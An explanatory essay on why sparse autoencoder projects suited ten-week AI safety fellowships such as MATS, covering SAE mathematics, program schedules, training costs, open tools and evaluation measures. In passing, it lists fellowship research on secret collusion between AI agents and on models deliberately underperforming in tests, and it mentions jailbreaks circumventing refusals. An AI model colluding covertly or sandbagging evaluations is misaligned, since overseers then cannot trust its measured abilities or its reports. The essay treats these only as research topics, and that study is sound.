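# Why sparse autoencoder projects suited ten-week AI safety research fellowships

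## Sparse autoencoders, the fellowship calendar and the question

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, and hope each dictionary entry will match a concept a person can recognise. The method spread quickly in 2023 and 2024. Many of the people working on it then were fellows in short AI safety research programs, chiefly MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which brings newcomers to Berkeley, California, for about ten weeks of research under an experienced mentor.

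In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on small open models. The first author gave MATS as an affiliation, and MATS's *Summer 2023* page lists the paper among that cohort's work. By the following winter, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind and a MATS mentor, had put SAEs on the syllabus for his applicants. Why did so many fellows work on this one method? It may have been the most promising one available, or their mentors may have chosen it for them. It may also have suited a project that had to start, produce results and end within ten weeks. Weighing these explanations takes some knowledge of what an SAE does and how a fellow's ten weeks were scheduled.

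### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a vector of numbers, the activations, for each token. Reading such a vector one entry at a time, by asking which texts make each entry large, works badly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, is no easier to read this way because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, there is little reason to expect its individual coordinates to line up with concepts.

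The leading explanation is superposition. A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but text contains far more than 512 concepts worth tracking. If each concept is rare, a model can give each its own direction, let the directions overlap, and lose little, because two concepts with overlapping directions seldom occur on the same token. Under this hypothesis, a concept is a direction that spans many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

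Anthropic's researchers tried to train language models without superposition but gave up, because a neuron that responds to several contexts can give a lower loss than one that responds to a single context, even when there is no superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* shows this with a toy calculation. Take a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is on for the first context only, the model predicts that token perfectly and assigns equal probability to three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for the first two contexts, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues therefore left the language model as it was and searched for the directions afterwards. This meant that a fellow with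 ten weeks could start from a model that somebody else had already trained.

### What an SAE computes

The search is an instance of dictionary learning, the older problem of writing each vector in a large set as a combination of a few entries from a shared dictionary. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical algorithms before settling on the SAE, which they call a weak one. They wanted a method that would scale to billions of data points, and they worried that a stronger algorithm might find directions in the activations that the language model itself could not use.

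Write $x$ for one activation vector, with $d$ entries. The encoder turns it into a longer vector $f$ with $m$ entries:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Here $W_{enc}$ is a matrix of weights, $b_{enc}$ is a vector of constants, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. Many papers call an entry of $f$ a feature. "Latent" is the clearer word, since "feature" also names the concept that the entry may or may not stand for. The decoder then maps the latents back to a vector of the original size:

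$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that belongs to one latent, so the output $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the loss:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' values, multiplied by a number $\alpha$ that the researcher picks. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, treat these three equations as the basic SAE and note that without the second term the network could reconstruct its input without separating anything. Early versions differed in detail. Cunningham and colleagues used one matrix for the encoder and its transpose for the decoder. They also fixed the length of each direction, because otherwise an SAE can shrink the second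 term by making its directions longer and its latents smaller. Bricken and colleagues subtracted the decoder's constant from $x$ before encoding.

A made-up case with two neurons and three concepts shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a language model represents Korean text by the direction (1, 0), HTTP requests by (0, 1) and academic citations by (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is then active on Korean text and on citations, the second on HTTP requests and on citations, and neither has a single meaning. Now take an SAE with three latents whose decoder columns are those three directions, with no decoder constant and with $\alpha = 0.2$. Its encoder computes, before ReLU:

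- latent 1: $x_1 - x_2 - 0.1$
- latent 2: $-1.5x_1 + x_2 - 0.1$
- latent 3: $2.5x_1 + 2.5x_2 - 12.6$

A token inside a citation produces the activation vector (3, 4), which is five times the citation direction. The encoder's three sums come to −1.1, −0.6 and 4.9, and ReLU leaves (0, 0, 4.9). The decoder multiplies the third direction by 4.9 and returns (2.94, 3.92). The squared error is 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01, the penalty is 0.2 × 4.9 = 0.98, and the loss is 0.99. The same SAE also sorts out the other two contexts:

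| Token | Activation vector | Sums before ReLU | Latents | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | (3, 4) | −1.1, −0.6, 4.9 | (0, 0, 4.9) | (2.94, 3.92) |
| Korean text | (5, 0) | 4.9, −7.6, −0.1 | (4.9, 0, 0) | (4.9, 0) |
| HTTP request | (0, 5) | −5.1, 4.9, −0.1 | (0, 4.9, 0) | (0, 4.9) |

The citation token could also be described as a mixture of Korean text and HTTP requests. Latents of (3, 4, 0) would rebuild (3, 4) exactly, but their penalty is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, so the description with one latent has the lower loss. The penalty also makes the reconstruction less accurate. With only the third latent active, at a value $c$, the loss is $(5-c)^2 + \alpha c$, which is lowest at $c = 5 - \alpha/2$. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the latent falls just short of 5. At $\alpha = 2$ it drops to 4 and the squared error rises to 1, and from $\alpha = 10$ upward the loss is lowest with the latent off.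 Much of the skill in training SAEs is in choosing how much reconstruction error to accept for a smaller penalty.

The example is also unrealistic because it gives the SAE the right directions. A real SAE has to find them from data, and nothing in the loss refers to meaning. Training rewards short, accurate descriptions. Whether these are also intelligible depends on whether language models store concepts as sparse directions, which in 2023 was a hypothesis supported by some encouraging cases. In one case, from Bricken and colleagues, text in Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one latent was active. The neuron that most resembled this latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers say they picked such examples because they were easy to analyse.

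A fellow in MATS's Winter 2023-24 cohort, mentored by Nanda and Arthur Conmy, announced twelve SAEs in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. GPT-2 small is an open language model that OpenAI released in 2019; it has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Each SAE had 32 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, or about 25,000. The average number of latents active on a token, which researchers call L0, ran from 12 at the first layer to 71 at the tenth. Reconstruction loss, which is the language model's own prediction loss when the SAE's output replaces its activations, was between 3.32 and 3.57, compared with 3.3 for the unmodified model. In the early layers, up to a fifth of the latents were dead, meaning that they never activated and so wasted space in the dictionary. To find out what the other latents responded to, the fellow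 generated feature dashboards, pages that show the texts on which a latent is most active and the output words it promotes. One latent in an early layer promoted the first names of presidents.

### The calendar of a MATS winter

That fellow was one of 63 in the cohort, chosen from 429 applicants. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, all MATS staff or contributors, give the program's dates and requirements in the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*.

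| Stage | Dates | Who took part | What it led to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training phase | 20 November to 22 December 2023 | Nanda's 30 trainees, remotely | A two-week research sprint, on which Nanda based his selection |
| Research phase | 8 January to 15 March 2024 | All 63 fellows, most of them in Berkeley | A research plan halfway, a ten-minute talk at the end |
| Extension phase | 1 April to 19 July 2024 | 36 of the 50 fellows who applied, with two more applications pending | Publications and plans for a career |

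Nanda first tested applicants by asking them to spend about ten hours, and at most sixteen, on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and show him their progress. Those who passed had three weeks of live sessions, pair programming and reading groups. The lectures covered SAEs, and the reading list included *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic had published less than seven weeks before the training began. Trainees then worked in pairs on a two-week sprint that decided who stayed. Ten of the thirty went on to Berkeley, where the accepted pairs continued their sprint projects. So for Nanda's fellows the "ten-week project" was really about twelve weeks of work with a break in the middle, and they chose the topic in December, under pressure from the sprint's deadline.

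Fellows with other mentors skipped the training phase and instead had a weekly discussion of AI safety strategy during the first seven weeks of the research phase. The median fellow attended four of the seven discussions. Fellows reported that the median mentor spent only two hours a week communicating with them. Research managers on the MATS staff added some supervision through weekly check-ins.

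Around the fifth week, every fellow had to submit a research plan that named a threat from AI, explained how the research would reduce it, and laid out a project with specific goals. Alumni of the program graded the plans. MATS decided who entered the extension phase based on the mentor's endorsement, the plan's grade and whether the fellow had found outside funding. Many fellows reused parts of the plan in grant applications. The research phase ended with a two-day symposium, where each fellow gave a ten-minute talk to peers and to researchers from the Bay Area, who scored the talks. The extension started about two weeks later, so a fellow who wanted more time needed work to show by the middle of March. MATS expected projects to turn into publications during the extension.

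These lengths have changed over time. MATS lists the paper by Cunningham and colleagues as coming from its summer 2023 program, which had four weeks of remote training, eight weeks of research and a four-month extension. MATS now says its main program lasts 10 to 12 weeks and its extension 6 to 12 months, and it has kept both the midway plan and the closing symposium. The Autumn 2026 program lasts ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December. "Ten weeks" is therefore a round figure for eight to twelve weeks, and an argument about program format should not depend on the exact number.

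### Three explanations

On its page for the Winter 2023-24 cohort, MATS lists a paper on a new way to train SAEs and another on transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. It also lists work on secret collusion between AI agents and on models that deliberately underperform in tests. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that includes SAE research, featured in 37% of the fellows' talks.

The first explanation for the SAE projects is program format, meaning a fellowship's length, deadlines, compute, team size, selection steps and expected outputs. On this account, a fellow needed a question that took little compute to study on a small open model, gave visible results within weeks, left room for another fellow to work on a variant, and could become a paper soon afterwards. SAEs met all of these needs, so fellows drifted towards them. The closest published remarks are more general and don't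 specifically address ten-week fellowships. The *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* says mechanistic interpretability is an excellent on-ramp for newcomers, with "lots of pre-chewed projects ready to go", but suggests that the field probably has enough people by now. *The Field of AI Alignment* compares alignment research as a whole to the old joke about the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where the light is.

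If the ten-week format explains why fellows chose SAE projects, other short programs with other mentors should have produced SAE projects too, or projects with the same convenient properties. The same fellows should have moved to slower questions once an extension or a job gave them the time. And when SAEs lost favour, the fellowship projects that replaced them should have required as few resources and been as easy to divide. The format does not seem to have determined the topic by itself, because all 63 fellows worked to the same calendar and most of their talks were about something other than mechanistic interpretability. But it plausibly narrowed the choice of directions for fellows who had already joined an interpretability mentor.

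A simpler explanation for the concentration would be that fellows worked on SAEs because the evidence at the time suggested that SAEs had scientific merit. The fellow behind the GPT-2 small release made this argument, comparing SAEs to DNA sequencing, which cures no disease by itself but makes it possible to find new therapies. If this explanation is right, people without a ten-week deadline should have made the same bet, at Anthropic and elsewhere, and interest among fellows should have risen and fallen with the results while the calendar stayed much the same. The results since then are mixed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that simple baselines match fully trained SAEs, whereas Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs are especially good at discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. But a poor result in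 2026 does not make the choice of 2023 unreasonable, because that choice should be judged by the value someone could have expected at the time.

Fellows may also have had little say in their topics. MATS selects its mentors first and then admits fellows who meet the mentors' criteria, so a few senior mentors interested in SAEs could have filled a cohort with SAE projects whatever the program's length. If so, SAE projects should cluster under those mentors, fellows in other streams should have worked on other topics in the same ten weeks, and the topic should change when a mentor's views change, even if the program's schedule stays the same.

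The three factors can operate together and are sometimes hard to separate. A mentor who looks for projects that suit newcomers has the calendar in mind, and most researchers count tractability as part of merit. The research sprint is especially hard to classify. As a selection step with a deadline, it belongs to the program's format, but Nanda devised it, and most fellows with other mentors never went through anything like it. If two weeks in December favoured SAEs over slower questions, that is equally evidence for the influence of the short deadline and of the mentor who set it.

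## The case for program format: low cost on small open models

The ten-week format could have steered fellows towards SAEs only if someone with one rented graphics processor (GPU) and no engineering team could afford the work. Joseph Bloom, the fellow who released the twelve GPT-2 small SAEs in February 2024, reports in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* that one SAE took about three hours to train. A larger one he had trained a week earlier took 20 hours and might have cost about $10 on an A6000, an Nvidia workstation GPU.

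### The arithmetic of one SAE

Each of Bloom's SAEs has 24,576 latents, 32 for each of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. The encoder and the decoder each need one weight for every pairing of a dimension with a latent, so together they have 2 × 768 × 24,576 weights, or about 37.7 million. Bloom trained each SAE on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per weight per token of training, with two to compute the output and four to work out how to change the weights. By that rule, training one SAE takes 6 × 37.7 million weights × 300 million tokens, or about 6.8 × 10¹⁶ operations. Running the language model to get the activations takes two operations per weight per token. The twelve layers of GPT-2 small contain about 85 million weights, so this adds at most 5.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, for a total of at most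 1.2 × 10¹⁷.

Bloom's figure of $10 for 20 hours implies a rental price of 50 cents an hour. The last three rows of this table are arithmetic from that price and from his training times:

| | Earlier setup | Released SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | about 50,000 | 24,576 |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 300 million |
| Time for one SAE | about 20 hours | about 3 hours |
| Price of one SAE | about $10 | about $1.50 |
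| Price of all twelve layers | about $120 | about $18 |
| Runs per week on one GPU | 8 | 56 |

Memory was no obstacle either. Bloom's code kept a buffer of activations from about 500,000 tokens, refilling and shuffling it whenever training had used half of the activations. At four bytes per number, the buffer took up about 1.5 gigabytes.

Eighteen dollars covers twelve runs that work the first time. A real project also has failed runs, which add to the cost. Bloom describes training SAEs before these improvements as something of an art form, and he expected anyone who moved to another model to have to retune the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), the sparsity penalty and the amount of text. Even so, two fellows running one GPU day and night would have spent about $84 a week.

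### Where the saved hours came from

The time saved closely matches the reduction in work. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the compute for an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, if everything else stays the same. Bloom halved the latents and cut the text to three tenths, which should make training about 6.7 times faster, and going from 20 hours to 3 is a factor of 6.7. The close match is partly luck, because the figures are round and Bloom puts the earlier time at "12+ hours" elsewhere in the same post. But he clearly needed a way to get similar results from a smaller dictionary and less text, rather than faster hardware.

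Dead latents had made SAE training inefficient. If a latent's sum before ReLU is negative on every token, its output is always zero, training gets no signal about how to change it, and it stays dead. An SAE with 50,000 latents, half of them dead, has only 25,000 working latents but takes twice the compute of an SAE that size. Bloom had earlier dealt with this by resampling, which gives dead latents new weights partway through training. He resampled three times in each long run. Each time, the loss jumped and he had to wait for it to settle, which is one reason he needed a billion tokens.

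Arthur Conmy, Bloom's other mentor, had found that a learning-rate warmup kept many latents from dying. In *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, which covers experiments on a one-layer model, the warmup starts at a tenth of the normal learning rate and rises to the full rate over 1,000 steps. Bloom adopted a warmup and added ghost gradients, an extra loss term that pushes dead latents towards what the SAE fails to reconstruct. His first ghost-gradient code had a bug, and he later concluded that shrinking the dictionary had itself reduced the number of dead latents.

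Bloom's other change was to start training with the decoder's constant, $b_{dec}$, set to the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. This seemed to prevent dense latents, which are active on more than 1% of tokens and help the reconstruction a great deal but are usually impossible to interpret. In an informal check on some of his SAEs, he found that the constant ended training close to the median. But he thought that starting from the mean might have worked just as well.

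Bloom had learned most of this from others. Anthropic had recommended the geometric median from the start, and he learned of ghost gradients from its January update, within about a week of the three-hour runs. A fellow's cheap run therefore depended on many expensive ones at a company that published its advice. Fellows could also stop training far earlier than Anthropic did. Most of the runs in Conmy's post used 245 million tokens, compared with Anthropic's 20 billion, and his measures had mostly levelled off by then. Those measures were sparsity and how well the language model still predicted text. He considered interpretability and usefulness more important, but they were much harder to calculate.

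Shorter runs let a pair act on a result the same day. A pair that starts a 20-hour run one morning sees the result the next morning. If runs take 3 hours, they can look at one result before lunch, try a different penalty in the afternoon and leave several more runs going overnight. One GPU can complete 56 of these runs in a week, but few pairs could think of that many experiments worth running, so beyond some point the limit was their own time rather than the GPU's.

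Nanda's trainees did their research sprint in December 2023, but the three-hour runs came at the end of January, so the low price of those runs can't have drawn anyone to SAEs in December. A trainee using Bloom's older setup could have finished at most 16 runs on one GPU in the two-week sprint, for about $170. That was still affordable, and Conmy's one-layer model was a smaller starting point. The lower price can only have made it easier for the trainees to keep working on SAEs and for later fellows to join them.

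### Code and weights for the next fellow

Later fellows didn't have to pay even the $18. Bloom put his weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, where his page *GPT2-Small-SAEs* lists the settings he used. At four bytes per weight, one of his SAEs is a file of about 150 megabytes. A fellow who downloads it can run it with GPT-2 small on an ordinary laptop.

Bloom's training code became SAELens, an open software package for training and studying SAEs. It worked with TransformerLens, an existing library for reading and changing a language model's activations as the model runs. *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, which describes an early version of SAELens, shows how to load a released SAE in a few lines of code. It also includes a complete training configuration for GPT-2 small, with 300 million tokens and the penalty and learning rate already filled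 in. The project name in that configuration is "mats_sae_training_gpt2". Bloom wrote that the package would create value mainly by letting people with relatively little expertise train SAEs. He could run it on his MacBook, though he mostly used Nvidia GPUs. In the early version, the tutorials weren't well maintained, and he didn't know whether the tests still worked.

SAELens is now at version 6, loads SAEs that other groups have trained, and comes with tutorials that run in a browser. The example in its *Training SAEs* tutorial uses about 123 million tokens (30,000 steps with batches of 4,096), less than half of what Bloom used for each SAE in his release.

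Shared tools save people's time more than they save money. Before Bloom's release, a new fellow would have had to write a training loop, find out why half the latents were dead and build a way to inspect the rest. Two weeks of such work would take up a fifth of a ten-week project. After the release, the same fellow could start on the first day with an SAE that someone had already examined. This advantage grew because every project that used GPT-2 small added tools and results that made the model more convenient for the next project. Fellows could therefore have kept choosing SAEs even if another method had initially been equally promising.

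Some of the people who funded this work had fellows in mind. Tom McGrath, a former interpretability researcher at DeepMind, asked for $10,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, with Bloom as a collaborator. In *Train great open-source sparse autoencoders*, McGrath proposed to compare training methods carefully, publish a technical report and release good SAEs for a series of models. He planned to start with GPT-2 small "for MATS scholars" and move on to models of about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters as money allowed. The whole budget was for compute, and McGrath took no salary.

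The project raised $4,025, $4,000 of it from Neel Nanda. At Bloom's 50 cents an hour, that would buy about 8,000 hours on an A6000, enough to train his set of twelve SAEs more than 200 times. Training SAEs on GPT-2 small took only a small part of that, and the rest could go towards comparing methods and training on larger models. Nanda thought the comparison valuable because new training ideas were appearing with "wildly varying amounts of rigour behind them". He was less keen on funding open SAEs for their own sake, since his own team at Google DeepMind hoped to release some. He also disclosed that Bloom was in his MATS extension program and that he expected his MATS fellows to benefit from good open SAEs. A donor later asked about the project's status and whether it still needed money, but the page shows no reply.

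The grant is mixed evidence for the format explanation. It confirms that people thought MATS fellows needed ready-made SAEs on a small model, as expected if the explanation is right. But the donor was the mentor who had put SAEs on his applicants' syllabus, and his help was part of the reason his fellows could use the method with few resources.

### The price on a larger model

Training SAEs can take a lot of compute. In July 2024, Google DeepMind released a collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, its family of open language models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, and that the full count is above 2,000 because most come in several levels of sparsity. The team trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens, stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk, and used in total more than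 20% of the compute that went into training OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. Google DeepMind's announcement of the release, also titled *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts the total at about 15% of the compute used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, Gemma Scope used about 6.3 × 10²² operations, a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. Bloom's twelve SAEs took at most 1.4 × 10¹⁸, so Gemma Scope used roughly 40,000 times as much compute. No fellow could have attempted a project that size. Nanda and Conmy, who mentored Bloom's $18 project, also co-wrote Gemma Scope, one of the most expensive SAE projects of the year.

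Most of the difference comes from covering every layer of two models at several sizes and levels of sparsity. A single SAE takes much less compute. Lieberum and colleagues could process one batch for an SAE with 131,000 latents in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At 4,096 tokens per batch, 8 billion tokens take about two million batches, or a little over 24 hours. Enough storage is harder to find. The activations for one position in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes, and someone without that much disk space would have to generate them again for every run.

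Lieberum and colleagues describe the high cost of training a full set of SAEs as a limit on research outside industry, and they released theirs to remove that limit. A fellow can now load a Gemma Scope SAE with the same SAELens function that loads Bloom's. An SAE with 16,000 latents for the 2-billion-parameter model is a file of about 300 megabytes. Because Google DeepMind paid the enormous cost of training, SAE projects on better models became nearly free for everyone else. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, was even larger, with about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

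Fellows' compute budgets have also grown far beyond the cost of a small SAE. MATS offered each fellow $12,000 of compute for its twelve-week Summer 2026 program. It offers $8,000 a month in Autumn 2026, and up to $16,000 a month in technical tracks for the twelve-week program that starts in January 2027. Anthropic gives its own fellows about $15,000 a month. At Bloom's prices, one month of the autumn MATS budget would pay for his twelve SAEs more than 400 times.

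These sums don't show what fellows could spend in early 2024, when Bloom relied on Manifund donors and a grant from Lightspeed Grants. When a program's compute budget rises but its length stays at ten or twelve weeks, the format still favours quick projects but no longer favours such small models. If low cost was a large part of the attraction, fellows with thousands of dollars a month for compute should be less drawn to GPT-2 small, whatever they now think of SAEs.

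### Cheaper methods were available

Fellows choosing on computing cost alone would have used linear probes or steering vectors instead. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations with labelled examples, for instance to tell true statements from false ones. On GPT-2 small it has 769 parameters, one weight for each of the 768 dimensions plus a constant, compared with 37.7 million for the sparse autoencoder. A steering vector needs even less compute. The researcher runs a model on pairs of contrasting prompts, averages the difference in activations, and later adds that average to the activations to push the model's behaviour in that direction.

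*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of such pairs to get a less noisy vector than a single pair would give. Running 500 pairs with 200 tokens each through the smallest Llama 2, which has 7 billion weights, would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. One of Bloom's SAEs took up to 85 times as many operations, even though its language model had only about one eightieth of the weights. A more elaborate method in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) needs only about 15 minutes and 40 gigabytes of GPU memory to process 1,000 pairs.

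SAE researchers made this comparison too. Lieberum and colleagues called SAEs "highly expensive and difficult to train" next to probes and steering vectors, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, still describe full sets as costly by the same standard. Nanda later co-authored a method that AI Forensics advertises on its research page, *SAEs*, as 100 times faster to train than SAEs, which suggests that some researchers found SAE training expensive.

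Low cost made SAE projects possible for fellows, but it didn't make them the obvious choice. A fellow who only wanted to minimize compute costs would have trained probes, and could have done so on a much larger model.

A better comparison would include people's time as well as the GPU cost. Before training a probe, someone has to choose a concept and collect labelled examples of it, and a steering vector needs contrasting prompts. An SAE needs only ordinary text. For $1.50, a fellow with no hypothesis yet got 24,576 latents to look through and could decide afterwards which were interesting. That suits someone new to a field who has to find a question quickly. But much of the human work comes later, because someone still has to establish what a latent responds to and whether it matters. Published labelled datasets also reduce the advantage, since a fellow can use one to train a probe the same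 afternoon.

### What GPT-2 small could not show

Bloom chose GPT-2 small because interpretability researchers had studied it so much that it had become a "prototypical object of study". He didn't give price as his reason. His reason is a good one for questions about SAEs themselves, such as how many latents die or how the layers differ, where a small model may be as useful as a large one.

GPT-2 small is poorly suited to studying the behaviour that AI safety researchers worry about. OpenAI trained it only to continue web text, so it doesn't refuse harmful requests, and researchers can't use it to study how a jailbreak gets around a refusal. It is also too weak to work through a problem in several steps, so they can't use it to test whether a model's stated reasoning matches what happens inside it. When Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope, it noted that earlier SAE research had mostly looked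 at "tiny models or a single layer in larger models", and it listed jailbreaks and hallucinations among the problems that arise only in larger models.

The latents Bloom chose to display fit this description. One responded to the letter "c" where the tokenizer had split a word, and another to thanks and apologies. A latent in a late layer responded to violence and conflict. It is evidence about the topic of a text, though it sounds closer to a safety concern, and GPT-2 small would need such a latent to predict the next word of a war report.

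In the research plan that MATS required, a fellow working on GPT-2 small had to assume that what worked there would also work on models capable of causing harm. Bloom's hopes for SAEs depended on the same assumption. He thought a detailed understanding of model internals could help with proposals such as detecting when a model gives a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason.

Researchers with far more compute made a similar assumption. Anthropic's study of how SAE training scales used a four-layer transformer, and its researchers recommended small experiments to choose settings for expensive runs. They also warned that the link between an SAE's loss and its usefulness might break down at large enough scale. Anthropic could check this by training a large SAE, but a fellow in the winter of 2024 with a rented A6000 and a talk to give in mid-March usually could not.

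## The case for program format: numbers and pictures within weeks

Even when an experiment takes little compute, a fellow needs to find out quickly whether it worked. The usual measures of an SAE come from the training run or a short evaluation afterwards, and a script can then produce pages of examples that an outsider can read. This was convenient in a program where Nanda chose his fellows after a two-week sprint. It is less clear that good numbers and readable examples meant an SAE had found the concepts a language model uses.

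### Reading one row of Bloom's table

For each of the twelve SAEs, Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* reports L0, reconstruction loss and two further measures. Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

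The sums run over a sample of tokens, and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector. An SAE that always returned the average would score 0%, and one that reproduced every activation exactly would score 100%. The other measure is the share of latents that are not dead.

This row is for layer 8, which is the ninth of the twelve layers because Bloom counts from zero. The perplexity figures are calculated from his losses.

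| Measure | SAE at layer 8 | Perfect reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 92.57% | 100% |
| L0 | 65.47 of 24,576 latents | no known target |
| Live latents | 100% | no fixed value |
| Reconstruction loss | 3.45 | 3.3 |
| Perplexity | 31.5 | 27.1 |

On a typical token, about 65 of the nearly 25,000 latents are enough to rebuild most of the activation vector. The loss is harder to judge because it is on a logarithmic scale, but it can be converted to perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss. The unmodified model has a perplexity of 27, meaning it is as uncertain about the next token as if it were picking from 27 equally likely ones. Replacing the real activations with the SAE's output raises the perplexity to between 31 and 32, an increase of 16%.

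Many papers give the loss as a percentage called loss recovered. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define it as

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

where $H^*$ is the reconstruction loss, $H_{orig}$ is the unmodified model's loss, and $H_0$ is the loss after a researcher sets the activations to zero. The result depends heavily on $H_0$. Suppose that zeroing the activations raised the loss from 3.3 to 10. The SAE at layer 8 would then recover (3.45 − 10)/(3.3 − 10), or 98%. If zeroing raised it only to 4, the same SAE would recover 79%. Setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the model has computed so far, so $H_0$ is high and almost any SAE looks good. Bloom's companion page of training results, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, warns that the score inflates apparent quality for this reason.

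Commenters on Bloom's post disagreed about how to interpret these figures. He had called the reconstruction pretty good. One commenter replied that an increase of 0.3, roughly the worst in the table, is about the difference between the versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, with 2.8 billion and 410 million weights. Others doubted that losses are comparable across different datasets and tokenizers. Bloom conceded that he should have written "pretty good as compared to our previous results".

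Another researcher reran the evaluation on two of the SAEs and got matching L0 values but much worse reconstruction losses. Bloom had trained and tested on passages of 128 tokens, while the other researcher had used longer ones, on which the SAEs did badly. The figure of 3.45 therefore holds only for short passages, a limit not noted in the table. Still, an outsider could check a fellow's result with a short script and find the problem, which is harder to do with a verbal claim about how a model works.

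### From dashboards to automated scores

Bloom used feature dashboards to see what each latent responds to, which none of these measures shows. Callum McDougall wrote the dashboard code, reproducing a design from Anthropic. The code runs the language model and the SAE over 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, about 3.1 million tokens, and stores each latent's value on each token. It then prints the passages where each latent was most active. To find the output words that a latent promotes, it multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores.

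Someone reading a dashboard looks for what the top passages have in common and checks whether the promoted words fit. If every passage contains an apology or an expression of thanks, the reader has a hypothesis after a minute. A rare latent provides less evidence, since one that is active on one token in 100,000 would have about 31 examples in the whole sample.

The top passages are also a biased selection. If a latent responded strongly to apologies and weakly to a hundred other things, a page of its strongest examples would show only apologies. Bloom warned that such examples can be very misleading and suggested looking for misleading dashboards as a starter project.

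The developer of Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the latents of published SAEs, soon put the dashboards online. He uploaded more than 3,000 latents from each of Bloom's twelve layers and added a form where anyone could propose an explanation and have GPT-4 score it. An explanation of a latent for *Star Wars* scored 96. The site's page for *GPT2-Small* lists six sets of SAEs released between December 2023 and July 2024, two of them Bloom's. MATS fellows in Bloom's cohort organised a Neuronpedia "interpathon" as one of their own workshops.

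The site's use of GPT-4 came from a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2023. One language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short explanation. Another gets only the explanation and predicts the latent's value on each token of new text. The explanation's score depends on how well the predictions match the real values. Predicting every value is expensive, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed cheaper tests in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In detection, the scoring model identifies which whole passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it gets passages with some words marked and predicts whether the marked words are the ones that activate the latent. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that these tests cost about 150 times less.

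Explaining and scoring 540 latents this way for *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) cost about $50, or 9 cents per latent. Scoring accounted for $45 of the total. At the same price, interpreting all the latents in one of Bloom's SAEs would cost about $2,300, compared with $1.50 to train the SAE. Researchers usually score a random sample instead, and 100 latents would cost about $9.

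### Two weeks to have something to show

The sprint made quick results valuable. A pair had two weeks in December to show results, so a question that needed five weeks of preparation would have been a poor choice then, though feasible in the research phase.

The deadline could have influenced topics in two ways. Trainees could have anticipated it and picked something quick. Even if they ignored it, pairs with a visible result would probably have been more likely to get in, and they continued with the same topics. Only a third of the trainees continued, so this selection effect could have been large. Testing it would require a list of the sprint topics and each pair's outcome.

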